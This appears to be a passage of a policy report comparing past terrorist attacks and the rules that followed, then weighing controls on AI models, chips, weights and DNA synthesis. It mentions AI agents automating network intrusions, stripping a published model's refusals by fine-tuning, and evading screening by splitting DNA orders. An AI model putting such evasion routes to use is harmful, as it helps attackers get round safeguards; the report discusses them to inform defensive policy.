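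The definition described code by what it does, such as evading a computer's defences and then extracting data or changing how a program runs. Attackers write such code, but so do the people companies hire to test their defences. The controls covered the systems that create and operate the code and the technology for developing it. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to apply the controls, and security researchers protested that they might need an export licence to describe a newly discovered flaw to a foreign colleague or to the foreign company whose product contained it. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

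The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical, and dropped the proposal. American negotiators went back to the group, which in December 2017 exempted the disclosure of flaws and work on responding to attacks. The United States adopted a narrower rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision, with a broad exception for legitimate security work. The rule still did little about sellers in countries outside the group. A control that identified dangerous AI models by what they can do would also restrict legitimate security work, because a model that finds security holes is as useful to the people who repair them.

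### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

ARTEX, an open-source program for testing security, has since made the problem more urgent. It directs several AI agents to search a network for weaknesses, and connects to models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that criminals had used ARTEX since at least August and that some intrusions had gained high-level access in less than three hours. The original was no longer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from 8 October, but copies were still circulating, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). To contain ARTEX, governments would have had to act before it was published, when it was a testing tool with no victims.

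Most of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, often of 30% to 100%. Experts quoted in The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) blamed freely available AI agents. These firms profit from alarm about hacking, but several said they were turning customers away, which is harder to explain as marketing.

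Japan has changed its policy most clearly in response. The security firm Macnica counted 119 attacks there by 6 October 2026, compared with 86 in all of 2025, and Japan's computer emergency centre found that attackers had used AI tools. ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026) reported that on 9 October Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space". The declaration gave the government no new powers. In November the government announced an emergency package that includes AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that Japan would join international efforts to trace the hackers, but the measures in the package were domestic and mostly defensive.

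In the United States, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds went further and asked the administration in October for mandatory safety standards and independent testing of AI models, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January 2027, and one of their committee advisers said members felt pressure to respond to recent disruptions, including a nationwide halt to air traffic, which the transportation secretary attributed to a badly configured router. The adviser said in MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* that Congress had to fix the problem "whatever the cause", and the steps she described were reversing cuts to federal agencies and hiring more cybersecurity staff.

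## Why do attacks usually bring emergency powers, and when have binding rules followed?

After most of the attacks described so far, the attacked country's government made the first new rules. International rules came later, if at all, and rarely limited what states themselves could do. This is partly because a government has to persuade one group of people to accept exceptional measures at home and a quite different group to accept a treaty.

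### Who has to be persuaded

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) is the main statement of the theory, which applies whether or not the threat is real. A speaker, usually someone in authority such as a president, claims that something people value, often the nation, will not survive unless the government acts at once. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can break rules that normally bind it. If not, the speaker has only attempted to securitize the issue.

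Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, writes that the founders of securitization theory thought speakers were more likely to succeed if they used the language of survival and urgency, held a position of authority, and pointed to a threat that looks dangerous. Stritzel criticizes the founders for saying too little about the audience. They did not explain which audience matters when there are several, or what it means to persuade people who live under a dictator.

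After a terrorist attack, what a government can do depends heavily on whose approval it needs. Members of parliament can pass a detention law without expecting to be detained under it, but governments that approve a treaty will have to obey it themselves. In October 2002 the US Congress accepted President Bush's case that Iraq was a grave threat and authorised war. The UN Security Council never did, although Colin Powell made much the same case there in February 2003.

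An attack also has to hold attention long enough for someone to use that attention. Kingdon called a shock that pushes a subject onto the agenda a focusing event, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises Birkland's definition as an event that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. A bombing fits this definition well, but the release of a pathogen might not, because cases accumulate over weeks. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 took up a great deal of Congress's attention but didn't match the definition.

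Birkland used to assume that a disaster taught officials about the problem behind it. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues instead that a large event becomes a symbol to which each side attaches the remedy it already wanted. The event may break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it will not necessarily change policy. American school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

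### Three emergency laws

Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, according to Securing Europe, a research project on the history of security. He signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October. One senator and 66 members of the House voted against it. The act let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court, and let agents search a home and tell the owner afterwards. The government could also hold foreign terrorism suspects for up to seven days before charging them or starting to deport them. Some of the act's surveillance powers resembled proposals that Congress had rejected in the 1990s.

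Congress set expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent in 2006. In 2013 a leak revealed that the National Security Agency was using the power to obtain business records to collect details of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Congress ended that programme in 2015 and let the expanded power lapse in 2020.

The British government suspected some foreigners of terrorism but could not deport them, because they risked torture in their own countries, and it had no evidence it was willing to use in court. In December 2001, 94 days after the September 11 attacks, parliament let the home secretary detain them indefinitely without charge. This required Britain to suspend part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled by eight to one that the detention power was disproportionate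 and discriminatory, because British citizens who posed the same threat stayed free.

British judges can declare a law incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down, so the detentions continued until parliament replaced the power in March 2005. The government's defeat ended indefinite detention, but the new law allowed "control orders", which let officials impose curfews and electronic tags on people without a trial, now including British citizens.

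France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while the police were still dealing with attacks in Paris that killed 130 people. It used a 1955 law from the Algerian war that allows searches without a judge's warrant and house arrest on an official's order. Six days later the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency. Officials soon used the powers for other purposes, confining at least two dozen environmental activists to their homes during that winter's climate conference in Paris. President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again.

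France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, almost two years after it began. A law signed two days earlier had put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship, confine a suspect to one municipality and search homes, though searches now needed a judge's approval. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

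The pattern extends beyond these three countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. They found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely, and that repression generally rose substantially after a government declared one. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks. They see this as a challenge to the idea that emergencies work, though another possible explanation is that countries facing worse threats stay under emergency rule longer.

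### Why governments start at home

Governments can invoke emergency powers quickly, partly because the law often exists already. France needed only a decree to declare a state of emergency, while the plastic explosives treaty took effect more than nine years after Lockerbie. The Security Council can act as quickly as a national parliament, as it did with Resolution 1373, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the measure.

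A government also controls its own police and usually its own parliament, so no foreign state can block what it does. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes this politically easier. But their later study, *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), found that attacks themselves, rather than counter-terrorism laws or constitutional limits, drive governments' responses. The studies ask different questions about different countries, so they could both be right. Still, a well-written constitution may not hold a government back.

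Frightened people want to see the state doing something. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) argues that emergency powers should serve to reassure them. Terrorist attacks do not threaten the existence of a country like the United States, he argues, but they can cause short-term panic, and a temporary emergency regime can show people that the situation is under control. Soldiers at a railway station reassure people more than treaty negotiations do. However, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because they thought it would be unpopular.

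After an attack, police look for culprits, and the laws that follow mostly target people like them. The hijackers of 11 September used small knives, and the PATRIOT Act dealt mainly with suspects, their money and their communications. But governments sometimes control weapons or dangerous materials too. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's parliament took less than four weeks to ban most semi-automatic firearms, by 119 votes to 1. Britain's anti-terrorism act of December 2001, best known for indefinite detention, also required laboratories to tell the government which dangerous pathogens they held. Such controls are easier to pass when the dangerous item is easy to name and few voters need it.

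Finally, governments dislike binding themselves, and an attack can make them even less willing to do so. Britain in 2001 and France in 2015 both suspended human rights obligations they had accepted decades earlier. The treaties and resolutions governments have accepted after attacks usually do not restrict their own armies and weapons.

### Emergency law by order of the Security Council

Binding international rules and emergency powers can also come together. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of law and society, noticed that countries as different as Canada, China, Germany, Indonesia and Vanuatu passed very similar counter-terrorism laws after 2001. *The International Standardization of National Security Law* (Scheppele, 2010) attributes the similarity to a common command, Security Council Resolution 1373, rather than to the usual copying between countries. All 192 states then in the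 UN reported to the Council at least once. By 2003 its experts thought that 30 countries had complied fully, 60 were well on the way, 70 were willing but needed help, and only 20 were resisting.

Because the resolution left terrorism undefined, some governments defined it to suit themselves. Brunei's definition can cover a person who "counsels disobedience to the law". Scheppele's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, cites an Associated Press count of about 35,000 terrorism convictions in 66 countries in the decade after the attacks. More than half were in Turkey and China, where, by her account, most of those convicted were Kurds and Uighurs who had no part in the kind of terrorism the Council was trying to stop. Requiring countries to legislate may therefore give repressive governments new powers and an international excuse for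 using them.

Some of the Council's exceptional powers have become normal, while others have been curbed. A journal article, *International Authority and the Emergency Problematique*, finds that emergency powers of international organisations tend to become permanent, much as France's did. E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* cites the Council's law-making as a power that became normal despite early resistance. By contrast, people on the Council's blacklists of terrorism suspects at first had almost no way to challenge a freeze on their money, but years of political and legal pressure won them better protection.

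### The precedents side by side

The table below scores the precedents on the five-part scale, where 1 is emergency powers, 2 is a domestic input control, 3 is informal coordination, 4 is a binding duty to legislate, and 5 is a binding capability limit with verification. A 0 means nothing on the scale followed, and "4, input" marks a binding duty that includes an input control.

The table includes a rule only if the people who proposed it gave the event as a reason, and the rule counts only if governments adopted it within five years. The lag runs from the day the public learned of the event to the day governments adopted the rule, even if it took effect much later. Deaths exclude the attackers. A "draft" is an earlier text or proposal for the rule, and an "institution" is a body already responsible for the subject. The counts exclude the last three rows, which involve no single attack.

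| Event | Deaths | Rule that followed | Kind | Lag | Draft or institution beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings to Jordan, 1970 | None | Hague Convention | 4 | 3 months | Both |
| Cuban airliner, 1976 | 73 | None (a resolution of condemnation) | 0 | – | Institution |
| Air India, 1985 | 329 | No treaty | 0 | – | Institution |
| Pan Am 103, Lockerbie, 1988 | 270 | Plastic explosives convention | 4, input | 26 months | Institution |
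| Matsumoto sarin attack, 1994 | 8 | None | 0 | – | Neither for a sarin law |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 | Sarin law; law on surveillance of Aum | 2; 1 | 1 month; nearly 5 years | Neither for the sarin law |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | US ban on unmarked plastic explosives | 2 | 1 year | Draft (the 1991 treaty) |
| Truck bomb in Saudi Arabia, 1996 | 19 | Terrorist Bombings Convention | 4 | 18 months | Institution |
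| 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | USA PATRIOT Act; UK detention power; Resolution 1373 | 1; 1; 4 | 45 days; 94 days; 17 days | Both |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | US possession offence; laboratory register | 2; 2 | 3 weeks; 8 months | Draft |
| London bombings, 2005 | 52 | Longer detention before charge; EU limits on explosives precursors | 1; 4, input | 9 months; 7½ years (too late to count) | Institution |
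| Paris attacks, 2015 | 130 | State of emergency; stricter EU firearms rules | 1; 4, input | Same night; 18 months | Both |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–21 | 42–67 (estimate) | No binding rule | 0 | – | Institution |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None known | Orders to pipeline operators; Counter Ransomware Initiative | 1; 3 | 3 weeks; 5 months | Institution |
| Ransomware in Costa Rica, 2022 | None known | National emergency | 1 | 3 weeks | Existing emergency law |
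| *Khan network exposed, 2003–04* | – | Resolution 1540 | 4, input | 3–4 months | Draft |
| *Fear of nuclear terrorism* | – | Nuclear terrorism convention; amended convention on protecting material | 4; 4, input | – | Both |
| *Foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq, 2014* | – | Security Council ban on such travel | 4 | – | Both |

By a strict standard, an attack counts only if it produced a new binding input control or capability limit. Of the 15 attacks, only the Lockerbie bombing led to one worldwide. The Paris attacks also count if rules that bind only the European Union are included. Five days after those attacks, the European Commission proposed tighter firearms rules, including stricter standards for disabling old weapons, and the EU adopted them in May 2017. The EU had already been planning to revise the rules, so the attacks mainly brought the date forward. No row in the table contains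 a 5.

A lenient count includes any attack that was followed by a new binding international instrument. Four attacks were followed by global instruments: the 1970 hijackings, Lockerbie, the bombing in Saudi Arabia and 11 September. Paris is again a fifth if EU rules count.

Resolution 1373 requires states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists, which could be read generously as an input control. The table lists it as an ordinary duty to legislate because the resolution names no material and requires no licence or register. Counting it as an input control would raise the strict worldwide count from one to two.

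The table shows more domestic responses than international ones, but fewer than the usual picture of governments grabbing powers would suggest. Six of the 15 attacks led to emergency powers and three to domestic input controls. Tokyo led to both, so eight attacks in total led to new measures at home. The table understates domestic responses because its older rows come from histories of treaties, whose writers had little reason to record what police forces did. The 79-country study is better evidence that emergency powers are the normal response.

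### Five conditions for an international agreement

Earlier shocks, from nuclear accidents to COVID-19, suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely: a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and a ready solution. None of those shocks was a terrorist attack, so the table is a new but rough test of these conditions.

International institutions seem to be necessary for binding rules but far from sufficient. ICAO or the UN existed before all four worldwide instruments, but ICAO also existed when bombs destroyed the Cuban and Indian airliners, and no treaty followed.

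Cross-border harm predicts binding rules slightly better. Each of the four cases that led to such rules involved more than one country, through the victims, the attackers or the place attacked. The five attacks that stayed essentially within one country (Matsumoto, Tokyo, Oklahoma City, the anthrax letters and London) produced no binding international rule within five years. The railway-station attack would belong with these five unless the disease spread abroad. But ransomware crosses borders every day, and the only new treaty that covers it grew out of an older Russian proposal.

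Identifying the culprit matters less to whether binding rules follow than one might expect. Governments agreed on the plastic explosives treaty before anyone had been charged over Lockerbie. For that treaty, knowing what had been in the bomb was more useful than knowing who was responsible. Governments also agreed on the Terrorist Bombings Convention more than three years before American prosecutors brought charges over the bombing in Saudi Arabia. By contrast, the FBI named DarkSide within three days of the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

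A ready solution can be a finished text or a known technical fix. A finished text helped in 1970 and in 2001. After Lockerbie there was no text, but chemists already knew how to mark the explosive cheaply. The anthrax letters are the clearest counterexample, since the United States still refused a verification protocol that was complete when the letters arrived.

Political alignment explains more of the cases in the table than the other conditions do, but it is also the easiest to infer from the outcome, because any treaty that passed implies that interests aligned somehow. A test would need a judgement of alignment made before the outcome, and hardly anyone recorded one. An observer could, however, have seen in advance who was attacked. In all four worldwide cases, the United States was among the targets, and either the attack or its victims had crossed a border. The Cuban and Indian governments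 had as good a claim to a treaty but much less power to get one.

### A small and uneven sample

Chatham House, a British think tank, expects more from crises. Its *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting international regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and that an AI crisis could open a narrow window for cooperation. It accepts that not every crisis changes how the world is governed, and its examples of crises that did are Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. But only Chernobyl produced treaties. The financial crisis led to a board without binding powers and to banking standards that each country puts into its own law, and WannaCry mostly strengthened national agencies.

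Someone who starts from famous regimes and looks for the disaster before each one will usually find it, but will miss the disasters that produced no regime. Birkland admits a version of this problem in his own theory, since nobody can say how "focal" an event was until its effects are known.

The table has a milder form of the same bias. Of the more than 200,000 terrorist attacks recorded since 1970, it contains ones that people still discuss, often because a rule followed. Several large attacks are missing. Indonesia issued emergency regulations six days after bombs in Bali killed 202 people in October 2002. Three weeks after gunmen killed about 150 people, mostly children, at a school in Peshawar in December 2014, Pakistan amended its constitution to let military courts try terrorism suspects. Ten days after the siege of a school in Beslan ended in September 2004 with more than 330 dead,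 President Putin announced that Russians would no longer elect their regional governors. Adding such attacks would probably raise the share followed by emergency powers and lower the share followed by binding international rules.

Even without this bias, 15 cases would support only loose conclusions. If they were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 32%, and four successes with a rate from about 8% to 55%. The cases are also not independent, because the September 11 attacks influenced much of what governments did after the anthrax letters and the London bombings. The strict worldwide count depends on a single aircraft, whose wreckage happened to fall on land.

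Some countries did not follow the pattern. Japan's independent commission refused to ban Aum, although most of the public favoured a ban. Norway declared no emergency after a right-wing extremist killed 77 people in July 2011, and its prime minister promised "more democracy, more openness". Both countries made these choices after catching the main attackers, which may have made restraint easier.

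The last three rows of the table are harder to explain with a theory that ties binding rules to attacks. Governments adopted two binding input controls, Resolution 1540 and the amended convention on protecting nuclear material, without a new attack to prompt them. Only one worldwide binding input control followed the 15 attacks. The fear left by 11 September helped with both of the others, so they don't prove that foresight was enough, but they suggest that diplomats can use an old attack or a smuggling scandal to get binding rules adopted when a text is ready and no powerful state has to give up anything it wants to keep.

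## Which controls on AI models and compute would hold back a terrorist group?

A binding control on AI inputs could cover a model's weights, the chips that train and run it, or the physical supplies an attacker needs to act on its advice. The group in the railway-station case needed a copy of the model, a computer that could run it, and a pathogen. A control would have held the group back only by denying it one of these.

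### Training a model and running one

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion). Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for counting AI chips, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but a training run gets perhaps half of that in practice. A 10²⁶ FLOP run therefore needs about 6,300 H100s for a year, or 25,000 for three months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 25,000 would cost nearly $800 million.

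The finished model might have a trillion weights, which fill about a terabyte at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but holds 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them can hold the whole model, with a little room left for the conversation. That server would need nearly 800 years to train the model, but it can answer questions immediately. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of dollars an hour to rent. Storing each weight in half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality, would let the model fit on eight H100s. Smaller models need less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, published in 2025, runs on a single H100.

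A rule that starts at a training threshold therefore covers the company with 25,000 chips but not the group with eight. It also misses people who alter a published model, because removing its refusals or training it further on a narrow subject takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

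A government could still license large training runs. Developers would apply before training and accept conditions, such as safety tests and a ban on publishing the weights. Inspectors could find most unlicensed runs, since a run on 25,000 chips leaves purchase records and draws tens of megawatts of electricity. Developers could try to evade the rule by staying just below the threshold, spreading the work over several sites, training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, or moving abroad. But terrorists don't train frontier models, so a licence affects them only through its conditions on what happens to the weights.

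### Guarding the weights

Companies protect secret weights by limiting which employees can reach them, encrypting them, and capping how much data can leave the servers. The cap works because the file is so big. A thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than nine days at ten megabits per second, giving the company time to notice.

These measures work best against ordinary criminals and less well against foreign intelligence services and employees with legitimate access. Sharing weights with outsiders is also risky. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public website.

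A terrorist group probably couldn't break into a leading AI company, but it wouldn't need to if someone else stole a model file and it spread. A government can test a company's defences by hiring people to attack them. Other governments would have to take the result largely on trust, because showing the defences to a rival state's inspectors would also reveal their weak points.

### Limits on publishing weights

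Guarding a model's weights doesn't help once they have been published. A limit on publication would require developers to test a model first and withhold the weights if the tests showed dangerous abilities. This control would apply most directly to the railway-station case, if the company's home country had adopted it. Violations are easy to detect because anyone can see that a company has published a model, but by then the weights are already available. A developer could also publish from a country without the rule, or release the file anonymously.

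Governments cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. A court can order a website to delete the file and can punish the company, but a private copy still works offline, and whoever holds it controls any software that might make it expire. The controls therefore have to work before each model's first release.

Without such a limit, safeguards on closed models help only until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Scher and colleagues estimated around the same time that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Both estimates concern general ability and predate the models of 2026. An open-weight model could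 match a closed one in mathematics and still know much less virology, especially if its developer had left dangerous biology out of the training data.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had probably crossed the company's CB-1 threshold, came out in April 2026. An open-weight model of similar general ability would have been due in October 2026 if the lag is six months, or would be due in April 2027 if it is a year. During the lag, companies can repair the software flaws the closed model finds, and researchers can learn what attackers try to do with it. But the lag is too short for most new laws. The United States is giving itself about eleven months just to phase in the DNA rules it issued in November 2026.

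The value of the delay also depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, defenders who always have a better model than the attackers can keep finding flaws first. In biology, a fixed level of help may be enough for a trained person to make a weapon. Once an open-weight model passed that level, it would no longer matter that closed models were better.

### Checking customers

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ask customers who they are, scan their questions automatically, and reserve its most capable biology features for approved laboratories. These checks stop careless users and those with no alternative. Customers can evade them by using false identities, spreading their questions over several accounts, or going through an intermediary, as in the chikungunya grant application. They can also switch to a less careful provider. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can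 Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that Chinese models have done worse at withholding dangerous biological information, and that safeguards built into a model are less reliable in China because so many models there are open.

Cloud firms, which rent out chips, could check their customers too. They know who is paying and for how many chips, but usually not what the chips are running. They can easily spot a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but a group that rents eight for a weekend looks like any small business.

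A regulator could verify a provider's checks by sending it test questions and inspecting its records, much as bank supervisors do. Closer monitoring would reduce everyone else's privacy, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles.

### Tracking chips

Export controls require a seller to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to certain countries or buyers. Smugglers evade them with front companies, and a barred customer can sometimes rent the same chips in another country. A location check could make smuggling harder. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away.

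Such checks could reveal that a large shipment had gone to the wrong country, and the few companies that design and make the chips could help run the checks. But millions of chips already in use lack this feature. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to update the chips' software, and they think inspectors would at first need physical access. Even then, whoever kept the register would have to notice the loss of eight chips among millions.

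### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the control most likely to stop a small group that has AI advice but no pathogen, though it restricts neither models nor chips. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it chemically. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that suppliers in his industry compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

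Scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and companies started screening DNA orders soon afterwards. Private firms had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), but screening remained voluntary for companies. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying from suppliers that screen (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office). President Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025.

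The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative set out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* a week later. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
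- verify who its customers are and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The same rule covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Except for limited offline use, new machines must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated orders. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

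Its main gap is that it binds only people who take federal money, and the railway-station group would have had no federal grant. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to bear the cost. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from several companies, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules do not require anyone to replace the benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. NIST may not get enough money for its new duties.

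AI can weaken the screening itself. In October 2025 researchers showed that screening software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned to look different from known toxins. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the proteins would have been dangerous. The software firms distributed fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which argues that the software will need regular updates and someone to pay for them.

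Much of the industry wants a stricter law. Gammack complains that a supplier who skips screening may win the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill.

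An American screening law would not reach foreign suppliers that sell to foreign buyers, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to follow them. ChinaTalk thinks screening would suit US-Chinese talks because it costs AI developers almost nothing and is relatively easy to verify. Governments could, for example, test each other's suppliers by placing harmless orders that should raise an alarm.

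*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 in which more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, a determined buyer could look for one of the remaining suppliers, so Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through.

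Screening does not stop a person who takes a pathogen from a laboratory freezer, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did, or who finds one in nature. It is also irrelevant to chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

### Three designs for an agreement

Two academic papers propose extending Security Council Resolution 1540 to AI. The resolution currently counts an autonomous system as a "means of delivery" only if it was specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that dual-use AI therefore falls outside the resolution, and recommends naming AI explicitly and writing guidelines for governments. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, proposes either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She focuses mainly on autonomous drones and similar weapons,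 and sets aside how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

Neither paper includes draft clauses. If a new text followed the structure of Resolution 1540, it would forbid states from helping non-state actors obtain AI assistance for such weapons, and require laws against seeking or supplying that assistance. It would also require controls on inputs, such as secure storage of dangerous weights, customer checks and export licences. This would rate 4 on the five-part scale, as a binding duty to legislate that includes input controls. Its enforcement would presumably be as weak as Resolution 1540's.

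The legal gap may be smaller than Punzi thinks. Resolution 1540's "related materials" include technology on national control lists, and such lists already cover dual-use items like fermenters. If a state listed the weights of a dangerous model, its duties under the resolution would arguably extend to them. But each state would decide for itself, and a state that wanted to promote its own open-weight models would have a strong reason not to list them.

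The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is a plan for governments rather than a treaty. It proposes that officials license sales of advanced chips, track resales, and require features that could disable a chip outside its approved location. Companies would protect model weights against spies and insiders, and would help with the riskiest biology only for users they have checked. Most of these measures are a 2 (domestic input controls), and joint work between governments would make some of them a 3. They could become a 4 if a treaty or the Security Council required every state to adopt them. The plan leaves the great powers free to build what they like, apart from the threat of sabotage by their rivals.

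The third design would bind the great powers themselves. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement to stop anyone from building such AI until it is safe, with these main provisions:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring.
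- Nobody may keep chips with more than the combined power of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.
- Members find existing chips, track new ones, and let inspectors check how the chips are used.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or defeat the inspections.
- Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, and can respond to violations with sanctions or, in the end, by disrupting a forbidden project.

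A council, initially of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds, because a cluster of that size would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The agreement is a 5, a binding capability limit with verification, and it restricts research more than the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

The agreement would do little about a terrorist who already has a model. The server with eight H200s falls below the limit of 16, so nobody would inspect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took at least four times the compute that the agreement would allow, and both are already available to download. They acknowledge that their design concentrates on training, and that controlling the use of a dangerous model "would require more invasive measures". The agreement would help against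 terrorism by preventing stronger open-weight models from appearing. A limit on publishing weights could achieve much of that without stopping the training of new models, although someone could still steal the weights.

### The case against

Strict controls on models would also hinder people working on defence. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and small security firms can use one to look for flaws in their clients' networks. The failed attempt to control intrusion software had the same problem. In biology, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, work that might lead to new treatments. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

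Scher and colleagues reply that defending against some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be hopelessly expensive. Even where defenders would eventually win, they might need years to catch up. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it doesn't show that limits on models would protect people better than faster vaccine production. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

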